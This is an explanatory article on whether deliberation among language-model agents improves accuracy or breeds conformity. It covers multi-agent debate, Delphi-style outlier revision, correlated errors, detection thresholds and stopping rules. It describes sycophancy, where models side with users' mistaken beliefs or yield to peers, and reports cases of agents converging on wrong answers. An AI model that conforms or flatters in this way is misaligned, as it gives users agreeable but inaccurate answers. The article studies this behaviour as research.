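# Whether deliberation among language models improves group accuracy or conformity

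## What is deliberation among language models, and how is it judged?

Deliberation among language models is a way of getting one answer out of several. A language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, picks its words partly at random, so asking it the same question five times may produce three different answers. In deliberation, several running copies answer the question, see information about one another's answers, and may then change their own. Each copy is called an agent and has its own prompt and answer. The agents that answer the same question form a panel, which is homogeneous if they all run on one model and diverse if they run on several. A round is one pass in which the agents give or revise their answers. In some procedures, every agent is free to revise its answer. In others, which are similar to the Delphi method for human experts, only the agents whose answers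 are far from the rest must reconsider.

A panel of agents is meant to catch mistakes that a lone agent would miss, but the agents may instead agree on a wrong answer.

### One debate from start to finish

The most common form of deliberation is multi-agent debate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, define it as a series of rounds. In the first, each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasons. In each later round, it receives the question again, along with its own and every other agent's last response, and writes a new response. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote over the final answers determines the group's answer.

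*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents debate a math problem over three rounds. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the agents must find the total number of gems. The correct answer is 595 (175 diamonds, 140 rubies and 280 emeralds). In the first round, one agent answers 595, while the other makes an algebra mistake and answers 225. In the second round, the mistaken agent adopts the other agent's figure of 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the third, it replies that it has reviewed the other solutions and agrees on 595. Because this last reply contains no new calculation, the transcript doesn't show whether the agent checked the sum or simply gave way.

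Du and colleagues, at MIT and Google Brain, introduced debate in this form in May 2023. They mostly ran three ChatGPT agents for two rounds, and reported better results than a single agent on six tasks, from arithmetic to biographies of computer scientists. Later designs differ mainly in how they end the debate. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) found that debates usually end by majority vote, a judge's decision, or consensus, nearly always with a cap on rounds. It also noted that some papers don't make clear whether they mean consensus or only a majority.

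"Debate" has an older meaning in AI safety, where it is a proposal for overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. Agents argue in front of a judge, often a human or a weaker model, and the exchange is supposed to expose contradictions that the judge would have missed alone. The debaters don't have to change their answers, and success depends on whether the judge decides correctly. In deliberation, the output is the agents' own revised answers.

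### Accuracy and agreement

Three easily confused measures describe how a panel performs. The average agent's accuracy is the share of all individual answers that are right. The group answer's accuracy is the share of questions on which the panel's single final answer is right. Agreement is how often the agents give the same answer, right or wrong.

Some recent papers measure agreement and accuracy separately. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts how many questions on which agents initially disagree end in unanimity, and how many of those unanimous answers are correct. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports a wrong-unanimity rate, the share of questions on which all three agents settle on the same wrong answer.

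When an agent changes its answer, the change is a correction if it goes from wrong to right and a corruption if it goes from right to wrong. The average agent's accuracy rises by the number of corrections minus the number of corruptions, divided by the total number of answers. Suppose five agents each answer ten yes-or-no questions, giving fifty answers, and that on every question they start with a 3–2 split and end in unanimity.

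| What happens | Corrections | Corruptions | Average agent | Group answer | Unanimous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All join the majority, which is right on 6 questions | 12 | 8 | 52% → 60% | 60% → 60% | 0 → 10 |
| All join the majority, which is right on 4 questions | 8 | 12 | 48% → 40% | 40% → 40% | 0 → 10 |
| As in the top row, but on 2 of the 6 questions the wrong minority wins everyone over | 8 | 14 | 52% → 40% | 60% → 40% | 0 → 10 |

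In every row, agreement rises from none to total, but the group answer never improves. The average agent in the top row gains eight points, which looks like learning, but the panel ends up only as accurate as an initial majority vote would have been. When every agent joins the initial majority, the final answer must be the one that vote would have chosen. An improvement in the average agent is therefore no evidence that deliberation helped.

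Corruptions can outnumber corrections in real tests too. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, plain debate turned 14.85% of responses from right to wrong and only 6.11% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell from about 81.7% to 72.9%. The paper used plain debate as a baseline for its own rival method, and a more careful set-up might have done better. Unanimity is also an unreliable sign that an answer is correct. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) tests the rule "stop as soon as all agents agree", and the accuracy of answers accepted before the last round ranged from 67.9% in one subject area to 94.9% in another.

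### Conformity and sycophancy

Conformity means changing an answer because others hold a different one, not because of the reasons they give. Sycophancy is a model's learned tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. It first drew attention in chatbots that sided with their users' mistaken beliefs, and Wynn and colleagues ask whether models also show it toward other agents. Training on human ratings is a commonly suspected cause, because it can reward agreeable answers. In 2023, Du and colleagues found their agents relatively "agreeable" and suspected the same cause.

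Conformity is something an agent does in a particular exchange, and sycophancy is one possible explanation for it. Another is that the agent treats the majority's answer as evidence. If nine agents give one answer and the tenth gives another, the count is evidence, sometimes good evidence, that the tenth is wrong, and the tenth might change its answer for that reason without being sycophantic. Sycophancy can also occur without a majority, when an agent defers to a single insistent partner. An agent that changes its answer because a peer's argument looks sound is neither conforming nor being sycophantic, even if the argument turns out to be bad. Being persuaded by a bad argument is a different kind of corruption and probably needs a different remedy.

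The literature uses "sycophancy" and "conformity" loosely. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) combines them in the term "sycophantic conformity", meaning the uncritical adoption of the majority's answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it sycophancy when a model that must choose between two lines of reasoning favours the one with more supporters, even where its evidence is weaker. No one is pressing that model to agree, so "conformity" seems the better term.

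### Why ten copies are not ten opinions

The classic case for asking many rather than one comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and the voters' successes are independent of one another. Then the probability that a majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters n and approaches 1:

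P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2.

If three independent voters are each right with probability 0.7, their majority is right with probability 0.784. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a probability of 0.938 for fourteen AI advisers of the same quality, with ties broken by a coin toss. That probability drops to 0.845 when the advisers split 8–6.

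All of this depends on the votes being independent. Agents that have not seen each other's answers may still not be independent, because a common cause can make them all go wrong together. Human jurors, for example, could all be misled by the same lying witness. Ten copies of one model have the same training, the same parameters and usually the same prompt, so they usually differ only in the random choice of words.

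Suppose a model gets 70% of a test right. If it has a 70% chance on each question, a vote among ten copies will be right about 90% of the time. If instead it always answers 70% of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, the vote will be right 70% of the time, and the other nine copies add nothing. Real models lie somewhere in between. As the number of copies grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most likely answer. On the remaining questions, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out, more samples only reinforce the wrong vote. Longer reasoning does not remove the problem, because it makes a model wrong less often but concentrates the errors that remain, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026).

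Using a diverse panel of models helps less than one would expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

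Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such correlations into a head count. If k voters have errors with an average pairwise correlation r, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

independent voters. Nine models from seven families, judging how pairs of sentences relate, had r = 0.391, which comes to 2.18 voters. However many models one adds at that correlation, the total stays below about 2.6. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, against roughly 94% for nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns, and even its unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. One reservation is that Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so a shared but defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence counts as a shared error. The exact figure may not carry over to questions with firmer answers.

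Numerical answers suffer in the same way. If n forecasters have errors of equal variance σ² and pairwise correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ² · (r + (1 − r)/n).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a mean error correlation of 0.77 between three leading models' forecasts, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 cuts the typical random error by about 8%, while averaging three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 would cut it by about 32%.

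Despite this, deliberation may still work, and it may even achieve more than voting can. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. Exchanging reasons might help a panel identify the correct answer when a vote does not, if the agents hold different information or have made different mistakes, as in the gem puzzle. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also observes that groups whose members already reason alike gain little from deliberating, and the members of a homogeneous panel reason very much alike.

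### What a fair test compares

Debate uses much more computation than a single response. Three agents that answer once and revise twice produce nine responses, and the later ones take more computation because each agent also has to read what the others wrote. Outperforming one response from one agent is therefore weak evidence that debate itself helps. A fair test compares debate with alternatives that use the same amount of computation.

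One baseline is a single agent, preferably the best in the panel, given the panel's whole budget to reason at length. Another is a majority vote among independent answers, which separates the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having several agents. For numerical questions, the mean or median of the independent answers serves the same purpose. If agents merely drift to the group's average, discussion gives the same result as averaging their initial answers. A third baseline is self-revision, in which each agent reconsiders its answer without seeing anyone else's. This helps show whether a change came from a peer's argument or just from a second look.

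Du and colleagues made some of these comparisons. On arithmetic, a single agent scored 67.0%, an agent that reflected on its own answer 72.1%, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. Debate beat the vote by a wide margin, but the vote used only one answer from each of three agents, so debate had at least twice as many responses to work with. Their table of factual tasks does not include a majority vote.

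Smaller details of the setup can also bias a comparison. *Who Convinced Whom?* notes that answers a program cannot read are counted as wrong and are most common in the first round. A vote taken in that round therefore looks less accurate than it is, and debate gets credit for fixing the formatting. *The Cost of Consensus* adds a control in which agents receive reasoning about unrelated problems, to measure how much any extra text disrupts their answers.

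Whether deliberation appears to help can depend on the baseline. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), the agents in a failed multi-agent system tried to identify which component had caused the failure. Each agent assessed its own conduct, read the others' assessments, questioned them and then voted in private. This procedure beat a single model acting as evaluator in eight of nine settings, but the agents beat the evaluator in all nine when they only assessed themselves and voted. Reading each other's assessments had tended to draw them towards blaming the same component, often the wrong one.

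## How does a procedure that asks outliers to revise work?

In outlier revision, a program measures how far each agent's answer is from the group's and prompts only the distant agents to reconsider, which makes the procedure more selective than ordinary multi-agent debate. Because it relies on distance, it suits numerical answers such as forecasts, grades and prison terms. Multiple-choice answers usually have no measurable distance between them, so an outlier is an agent in the minority.

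### The loop

1. Each of n agents answers alone, giving a number xᵢ and usually its reasons.
2. A program computes the group's centre, usually the mean or the median of the answers.
3. It computes each agent's deviation, which is xᵢ minus the centre.
4. It flags every agent whose deviation exceeds a threshold in either direction.
5. Each flagged agent receives a revision prompt, which gives it some information about the other answers and asks it to reconsider. The agent may return a new number or keep the old one.
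6. The program recomputes the centre and everyone's deviation, including those of agents that have not moved.
7. If no agent is now over the threshold, or the panel has reached a round limit, the loop stops and the centre becomes the panel's answer. Otherwise it returns to step 5.

Suppose five agents estimate a quantity as 40, 42, 44, 46 and 88, the panel's answer is their mean, and the program asks any agent more than 20 from the mean to revise. The mean is 52. The first four estimates are within 12 of it and the last is 36 above it, so the program prompts only the last agent. If that agent revises to 52, the mean falls to 44.8, the largest deviation is 7.2, and the loop stops. The new answer is more accurate only if the true value is below 48.4.

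Step 6 can turn an agent into an outlier even if its own answer hasn't changed. Suppose a panel answers 40, 40, 40, 70 and 100, with the same threshold. The mean is 58, and only the agent at 100 is over the threshold. Once it revises to 58, the mean falls to 49.6, and the agent at 70 becomes an outlier because it is now 20.4 away. Repeating the loop can therefore lead the members of a minority to revise one at a time.

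### From justifying an answer to changing it

Going back to the people with extreme estimates is part of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed in the 1950s to pool experts' opinions. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, lists three features of the method, each meant to correct a fault of committees. Panellists answer separately and anonymously, so the most dominant member cannot sway the rest. The organisers control what each panellist hears about the others, which cuts out irrelevant talk. A statistic, usually the median, represents the group's opinion, so nobody has to compromise to produce a joint answer.

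*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) gives an example in which experts use four questionnaires to forecast the world's population in the year 2000. In the first, they give an estimate and rate their own competence. In the second, they see the median and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers), may revise their estimates, and give their reasons. For instance, people with low estimates cite birth control and rising prosperity, while people with high ones cite medical and agricultural advances. In the third, they read and criticize these reasons. In the fourth, they read the criticisms and give a final estimate. The median of the final estimates is the group's forecast.

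Brown's version asks everyone for reasons, but in Dalkey's typical exercise the organisers ask only panellists whose answers are far from the median, for example outside the interquartile range. They then summarise these reasons for the whole panel and collect counter-arguments. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes the request as an invitation to defend or re-evaluate an answer, so panellists could always either move toward the group or keep their answers. Dalkey did not particularly try to reach unanimity. He expected a spread of opinions at the end and saw this as another safeguard against pressure to conform.

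RAND's researchers also expected computers to take over part of the work. Brown imagined each expert at a console, with a computer doing the clerk's job of summarising the answers and sending the summary back. Replacing the panellists and organisers as well changes the method in ways that are easy to overlook.

The main change is that a successful defence no longer stops the prompts. In the loop above, an agent that defends 88 with an excellent argument is still 36 away from the mean, so the program flags and prompts it again. This turns a request to justify the answer into a repeated request to change it. The prompts stop only if the agent moves towards the mean, the loop reaches its round limit, or the other agents move towards 88, which they have no reason to do because the program hasn't prompted them.

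In Delphi, the outlier's reasons go to the rest of the panel, and OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of a forecasting textbook, suggests that the facilitator may draw everyone's attention to them. In the basic loop, only flagged agents receive anything, so if the agent at 88 knows something that the other four have missed, they never find out.

In studies with people, time and dropout limited the pressure on dissenters to revise. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study with people typically takes three to four months. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) adds that panellists tend to drop out after each round and suggests that three rounds are generally enough. A language model agent can be asked to revise a tenth time with little delay, and it can't drop out.

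### Which agents count as outliers

The detection rule can determine whether the loop ever starts. In the table, m is the mean of all n answers, s is their sample standard deviation (the usual measure of spread, calculated with n − 1 as the divisor), and abs( ) is a number's size without its sign.

| Rule | Condition | Result for 40, 42, 44, 46, 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance from the mean | abs(xᵢ − m) > t | 88 is 36 away, so t = 20 catches it |
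| Standard deviations from the mean | abs(xᵢ − m) > k · s | 88 is 1.78 deviations away, so k = 2 misses it |
| Distance from the mean of the other agents | abs(xᵢ − m₋ᵢ) > t, where m₋ᵢ leaves out agent i | 88 is 45 away from 43, so t = 20 catches it |
| Range across the panel | highest − lowest > t | The range is 48, so t = 20 marks the question as disputed but no particular agent |

A fixed distance is easy to understand, but the designer has to know the scale of the answers. A threshold of 20 may be sensible for essays marked out of 100 but useless for estimates of a city's population. A threshold in standard deviations adapts to the spread of the answers, but it works less well in a small panel, where the outlier itself produces most of that spread.

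The limit follows from a short calculation. Let one agent lie a distance d from the mean. The other n − 1 deviations must add up to −d, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, in which case it is d²/(n − 1). The sum of all the squared deviations is then at least

d² + d²/(n − 1) = d² · n/(n − 1).

Dividing by n − 1 gives the smallest possible sample variance, and taking the square root gives

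d/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n.

For five agents the ceiling is 4/√5, or 1.79. A rule that flags anyone more than two standard deviations from the mean can never fire in a panel of five, however absurd one of the answers is. In the example, replacing 88 with 880 raises the last agent's distance only from 1.78 to 1.79 deviations. (Some software divides by n instead of n − 1 when it computes the standard deviation. The ceiling for five agents is then exactly 2, so the rule still never fires.)

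| Agents in the panel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible distance, in sample standard deviations | 1.15 | 1.50 | 1.79 | 2.04 | 2.85 | 3.02 |

A two-deviation rule therefore needs at least six agents, and with six it flags an outlier only if the other five give nearly the same answer. A three-deviation rule needs eleven. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) reports that debates typically use three to five agents. With so few, a two-deviation rule never flags anyone, so the loop always stops at once, and its designer might mistake the lack of outliers for agreement.

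Lowering the threshold to 1.5 standard deviations catches the agent at 88 but creates a different problem. After the agent revises to 52, the standard deviation falls from 20.2 to 4.6, and 52 is still 1.56 deviations from the new mean of 44.8. The program flags the same agent again, although all five answers now lie within 12 of one another. Because the standard deviation shrinks as the answers converge, the rule can keep flagging outliers even when no reader would call the answers different.

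Delphi's interquartile range has the same property in a stronger form. If the quartiles in a panel of five are the second and fourth answers and there are no ties, the lowest and highest answers always fall outside the range, even if they are 42 and 43. This does no harm when outliers are only asked for their reasons. But a loop that ran until no answer was outside the range would keep pressing the agents with the lowest and highest answers to revise until they matched their neighbours.

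An outlier that is included when calculating the centre can affect which other agents get flagged. If the fourth agent had answered 88 instead of 46, the mean would be 60.4, and a fixed threshold of 20 would flag the agent at 40 along with both agents at 88. Using the median, which would be 44, would avoid flagging the agent at 40.

Another remedy is to compare each agent only with the others. With a fixed threshold, this only rescales the distance, because an agent's distance from the mean of the others is always n/(n − 1) times its distance from the mean of all. In a panel of five, an answer 20 away from the mean of the others is 16 away from the mean of all five. Leaving the agent out of the standard deviation too makes more difference. The four answers from 40 to 46 have a standard deviation of 2.6, so 88 is more than 17 standard deviations from their mean. But this rule can be far too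 sensitive. If four copies of one model answer 43 and the fifth answers 44, the standard deviation of the four is zero and the fifth counts as infinitely far away, which could easily happen in a homogeneous panel.

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures bias by comparing each judge with the others, using a "consensus-deviation metric". Five models wrote explanations of how risky different kinds of merchant are for payment companies, and each model then scored all five sets of explanations from 0 to 10. For each set, the metric is a judge's score minus the mean score from the other judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 rated their own work 0.77 and 0.71 points above their peers' mean score, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated theirs 0.33 and 0.31 points below. Hiding the authorship reduced these gaps by about a quarter on average but did not reverse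 them.

Wang and colleagues then asked 26 people from the payments industry to score the same explanations. The models' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the experts', and the two models that had scored themselves lower than their peers scored them agreed best with the experts. A revision loop that raised those two models' scores toward the others' would probably have moved them away from the experts'. Deviation from the group measures disagreement, and treating it as error assumes that the group is right.

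### What the flagged agent gets to see

A revision prompt can give an agent very different kinds of information: the group's mean, the individual scores, the other agents' reasons, and a statement that the agent is an outlier. If the quantity in the example is a weight in kilograms and the last agent mistakenly answered in pounds, a real correction would change its answer from 88 to 40, because 88 pounds is 40 kilograms.

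If the agent sees only the mean, it learns that the panel's figure is 52 and that its own is much higher. It might reread the question and notice the unit, but an agent under self-revision might do that too. Otherwise it can only move toward 52, which is a poor target because the mean includes the agent's own mistake. The other four answers average 43.

The individual scores show the agent that the other four are close together and that its own is the outlier. This is better evidence, because four scattered scores would give the agent much less reason to revise its own. The scores also show a clear majority, which could sway an agent that tends to follow majorities.

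Reasons let the agent find its mistake. If another agent's explanation mentions kilograms, the last agent can convert its figure and answer 40, which it could not have reached by moving to the mean. Reasons can also mislead, and they make the prompt longer.

Telling an agent that it is an outlier gives it almost no new information if it already sees the numbers, but it does hint that the answer is wrong and that someone would like a different one. A sycophantic model may respond to that hint alone. The request can instead accept the disagreement and ask for an argument. Rowe and Wright describe the classical Delphi request this way, as asking panellists why they believe they are right although most of the panel disagrees. In their own experiments with people, showing participants reasons improved accuracy more than showing them averages did.

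Most published systems for language models share the panellists' reasons, but differ in how much else they reveal. In Scalable Delphi, Lorenz and Fritz give each panellist a different expert persona and use another model as the mediator. After each round, the mediator writes a summary with statistics on the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement and disagreement. Every panellist receives the same summary, which does not attribute views to particular experts, so the mediator does not single anyone out.

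AgentsBench, the system in Jiang and Yang's *Agents on the Bench* (2024), has no anonymity. It simulates a panel of professional and lay judges who agree on a prison term. In the worked case, the presiding judge proposes a sentence, opens the discussion by summarising each judge's position by name, and then moderates the debate. The same agent also decides when the panel agrees. An actual court may work like this, but the arrangement reintroduces the dominant individual whom Delphi's designers wanted to remove.

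### When the loop stops

The simplest stopping rule, used in step 7, ends the loop when no agent is over the threshold. It needs a round limit because an agent may not revise its answer. The designer must also decide what happens when a panel reaches that limit. Taking the median of the remaining answers limits how far one outlier can shift the result.

For Delphi, Rowe and Wright instead advise continuing until the answers stop changing much, which can happen while they are still far apart. They write that it would be a mistake to run more rounds to force consensus if panellists have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts. An automated loop could easily adopt this rule, for example by stopping when no agent has changed its answer by more than a small amount. Lorenz and Fritz fix the number of rounds in advance and then take the mean or the median.

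In AgentsBench, all the judges may revise their proposed prison sentences after each round of discussion. A model acting as presiding judge then decides whether the sentences and arguments are close enough, without using a numerical threshold. If the judges still disagree at the round limit, the presiding judge chooses the sentence. Jiang and Yang illustrate this with the case of a Chinese official who took 28,900 yuan in bribes and obtained another 300,000 by fraud. The presiding judge proposed 60 months, a second judge 48 and a lay judge 54. In the first round, the second judge kept to 48 months, citing the defendant's remorse and clean record. By the second round, all three had agreed on 54.

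The real court had imposed 58 months, and Jiang and Yang regard 54 as very close. But 54 is the mean and the median of the three opening proposals, so averaging them would have given the same sentence without any discussion. The presiding judge's original 60 was also closer to the court's sentence. One case proves little. Over 500 cases, AgentsBench running on GPT-4 scored 86.3% on a measure of closeness to the real sentence, against 81.0% for asking GPT-4 directly. Jiang and Yang did not compare AgentsBench with the average of several independent proposals, so the gain may come from having three opinions rather than from deliberation.

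Morandi's stopping rule is the most formal. It adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised for deciding, one observation at a time, whether the evidence is strong enough to stop collecting more. After every round of a debate, a judge model gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents agree. The test compares how likely that score would be if the agents had converged, f₁(s), with how likely it would be if they had not, f₀(s), and adds up the logarithms over the rounds:

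Λ = Σ log( f₁(s) / f₀(s) )

The procedure ends the debate and declares consensus once Λ reaches log((1 − β)/α), or declares no consensus once Λ falls to log(β/(1 − α)). α is the tolerated risk of declaring a consensus that does not exist, and β is the tolerated risk of missing one that does. With both at 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94. In Morandi's worked example, a first score of 0.85 contributes 4.71 and ends the debate with consensus, while a first score of 0.20 contributes −3.93 and ends it without consensus. A score of 0.65 would contribute about 1.5, so the debate would stop after two such rounds.

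In simulations, this test needed 2.38 rounds on average and reached the right verdict 98.3% of the time. Stopping at the first score of 0.85 or more took 6.79 rounds and was right 79.5% of the time, and stopping when the score changed by no more than 0.05 did no better than chance. The comparison favors the test because the simulated scores came from exactly the distributions it assumes, which Morandi had chosen to hit a target number of rounds. The scores were also independent from round to round, so their stability meant nothing. In a real debate, where each round builds on the last, stability could be more informative.

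The trial with real models is more instructive. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated 200 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 questions from MMLU. For these debates, Morandi calibrated the test on separate questions with known answers to distinguish convergence on a right answer from convergence on a wrong one.

| | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement score when the panel ended up right | 0.85 | 0.93 |
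| Average agreement score when it ended up wrong | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Model calls per question with the sequential test | 4.06 | 31.96 |
| Accuracy with the sequential test | 97.0% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy after five fixed rounds (15 calls) | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote on the first answers (3 calls) | 99.0% | 94.4% |

On the mathematics problems, agreement was a useful sign of correctness, and the test nearly always stopped after one round. On MMLU, the agents agreed as strongly when they were wrong as when they were right, so the test could not distinguish the two and ran to its limit of eight rounds on 99.5% of the questions. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, so on these questions the vote, which takes little compute, was as good as anything else. The MMLU scores are a reason for caution about step 7 of outlier revision, because "no outliers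 left" also measures agreement and is no better a sign of correctness than the judge's score was.

### How much of the loop existing systems run

*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026), a system for testing AI agents before release, comes closest to combining detection with revision. Three jurors read the transcript of an agent under test and score it from 0 to 10 on measures such as safety and resistance to manipulation. The jurors are language models, one instructed to be rigorous, one to be lenient, and one to look for hidden weaknesses. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores on a measure exceeds a threshold, the program marks that measure as contested. In "Delphi" mode, all three jurors then score it again after reading one another's reasoning. A "debate" mode allows several such rounds. The median becomes the final score.

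The range is a reasonable choice for three jurors because none of them can be more than 1.15 standard deviations from the mean. It flags the disputed measure rather than a juror, so all three must reconsider, not just a lone dissenter. Bousetouane does not aim for unanimity either. The program records a dissent when a juror remains well below the median, and warns when the final scores on all the measures are suspiciously high and uniform.

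The program reports a confidence of 1 minus a tenth of the range of the final scores. If the jurors score 4, 8 and 9, the median is 8 and the confidence is 0.5. If the strictest juror then moves from 4 to 7, the median is still 8, but the confidence rises to 0.8. It would rise by the same amount whether the juror had found a mistake or merely given way. Bousetouane's experiments compare large and small models as the jury, always in debate mode, so they don't show what scoring again contributes.

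None of the language-model systems discussed here runs the whole loop.

| System | Does it measure each agent's distance? | Who revises? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi with people (Dalkey) | Yes, against the median and interquartile range | Anyone may, and outliers must give reasons | Organisers' decision |
| Scalable Delphi (Lorenz and Fritz) | No | All agents | A set number of rounds |
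| AgentsBench (Jiang and Yang) | No | All agents | The presiding judge finds consensus, or a round limit |
| Sequential test (Morandi) | No, a judge model scores the panel's overall agreement | All agents | The test reaches a verdict, or a round limit |
| ProofAgent Harness (Bousetouane) | Only after the final scores, to record dissent | All jurors, on contested measures | One or more rounds of scoring again |
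| Consensus-deviation metric (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, against the mean of the others | Nobody | It has no rounds |

All of them begin with independent answers. Most leave out the steps that define outlier revision, which are flagging individual agents and asking only those agents to reconsider. Wang and colleagues identify the deviating judges but leave their scores unchanged, while the other language-model systems ask for revisions without first identifying a deviating agent. Results from these systems are only indirect evidence about outlier revision, because an agent that revises along with everyone else is under less pressure than one that has to revise alone.

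## When does revision towards the group reduce error in theory?

When an outlier moves towards the group, the panel agrees more, but its answer can get better or worse. For numerical answers, a short identity shows which happens. For multiple-choice answers, theorists have to model how agents respond to one another, and they reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about how persuasive a correct answer is.

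### The group's error and its members' errors

Let T be the true value, xᵢ the answer of agent i, and m the mean of the n answers. An agent's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth:

xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − m) + (m − T).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the agents gives three terms. The average of (xᵢ − m)² is the variance of the answers, and (m − T)² is the squared error of the group mean. The remaining term is 2(m − T) times the average of (xᵢ − m), which is zero because deviations from a mean always cancel. Therefore

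squared error of the group mean = average squared error of the agents − variance of their answers.

(The variance here divides by n, not by n − 1 as in the detection rules above.) The identity, sometimes called the diversity prediction theorem, is pure arithmetic, so it holds for any panel and any question, whether or not the agents are independent.

Revision towards the group usually lowers both terms on the right, so the group mean becomes more accurate only if the agents' average squared error falls by more than the variance does. In the panel that answered 40, 42, 44, 46 and 88, the last agent revised its answer from 88 to 52, which moved the mean from 52 to 44.8. The table shows the effect for two possible true values.

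| Truth | Stage | Agents' average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean | Squared error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Before | 392 | 328 | 64 | 256 |
| 60 | After | 248 | 17 | 231 | 256 |
| 43 | Before | 409 | 328 | 81 | 1 |
| 43 | After | 20.2 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 1 |

If the truth is 60, the agent that revises moves from 28 away to 8 away, and the average squared error falls by more than a third. But the group's error more than triples, because the overestimate of 88 had offset four underestimates. If the truth is 43, the same revision removes nearly all of the group's error.

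If all five agents had moved to 52 instead, their average squared error would have fallen from 392 to 64 and the variance to zero, but the group's answer would have stayed the same. Similarly, when everyone on a panel joins the initial majority, the panel's answer doesn't change.

The median is 44 before and after revision, and computing it requires no further calls to a model. The revised mean is closer to the truth than the original mean if the truth is below 48.4, and closer than the median if the truth is above 44.4. The revised mean is therefore the closest of the three only if the truth lies between 44.4 and 48.4, a narrow range for a panel whose answers run from 40 to 88.

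Revision can give a more accurate answer than the median if the outlying agent finds its mistake. If the last agent converts its answer from pounds to 40 kilograms, the mean becomes 42.4. With a true value of 43, the mean's squared error is then 0.36, which is lower than the median's. Outlier revision is worth doing only if it produces corrections like this one.

### When distance from the group is a sign of error

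Let o be the mean of the other agents' answers and d the distance from o to the outlier. The panel's mean is o + d/n, which for five agents is a fifth of the way from o to the outlier. After the outlier moves to that mean, the new mean is o + d/n², a twenty-fifth of the way. In the example, o is 43 and d is 45, so the mean falls from 52 to 44.8. The midpoint of the two means is 12% of the way from o to the outlier. Revision reduces error if the truth lies short of that midpoint and increases it if the truth lies beyond. Over many questions with outliers at a similar distance, whether revision helps on average depends on the average position of the truth.

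If the program kept prompting the outlier and it moved to the current mean each time, the weight of its original answer would shrink to 1/125, then 1/625, and so on. The panel's answer would approach 43, the mean of the other four. The program could get the same result immediately by deleting the outlier's answer.

Whether an outlier should get so little weight depends on how errors arise. If every agent's errors follow the same bell curve, centred on the truth, and there is no other information, the plain mean is the best estimate however far away one answer lies. The outlier should then keep its full 20% weight, and revision makes the panel less accurate on average. If agents usually make small errors but occasionally make a gross one, such as using the wrong unit, a distant answer is probably a blunder, and reducing its weight helps.

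The outlying agent may also have information that the others lack, such as a recent figure or a condition in the question that they overlooked. The truth then tends to lie near that agent's answer, and revising it towards the group discards the panel's most useful answer.

Revising towards the group therefore reduces error when members whose answers are far from the group's are more likely to be wrong, and increases it when they are more likely to know something the group doesn't.

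### A model in which debate is neutral

Options A and C have no mean, so for multiple-choice questions the issue is whether an exchange makes agents more likely to choose the right option. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, built a model in which, on average, it doesn't. Each agent has a positive number for every option, which works like a tally of earlier votes. Together, these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to each way of dividing belief among the options. A debate then works as follows:

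1. To answer, an agent draws one division of belief from its Dirichlet distribution and then picks an option at random according to that division. Overall, the chance of picking an option is that option's number divided by the agent's total.
2. The agent sees its own answer and those of its neighbours, the agents whose answers it receives.
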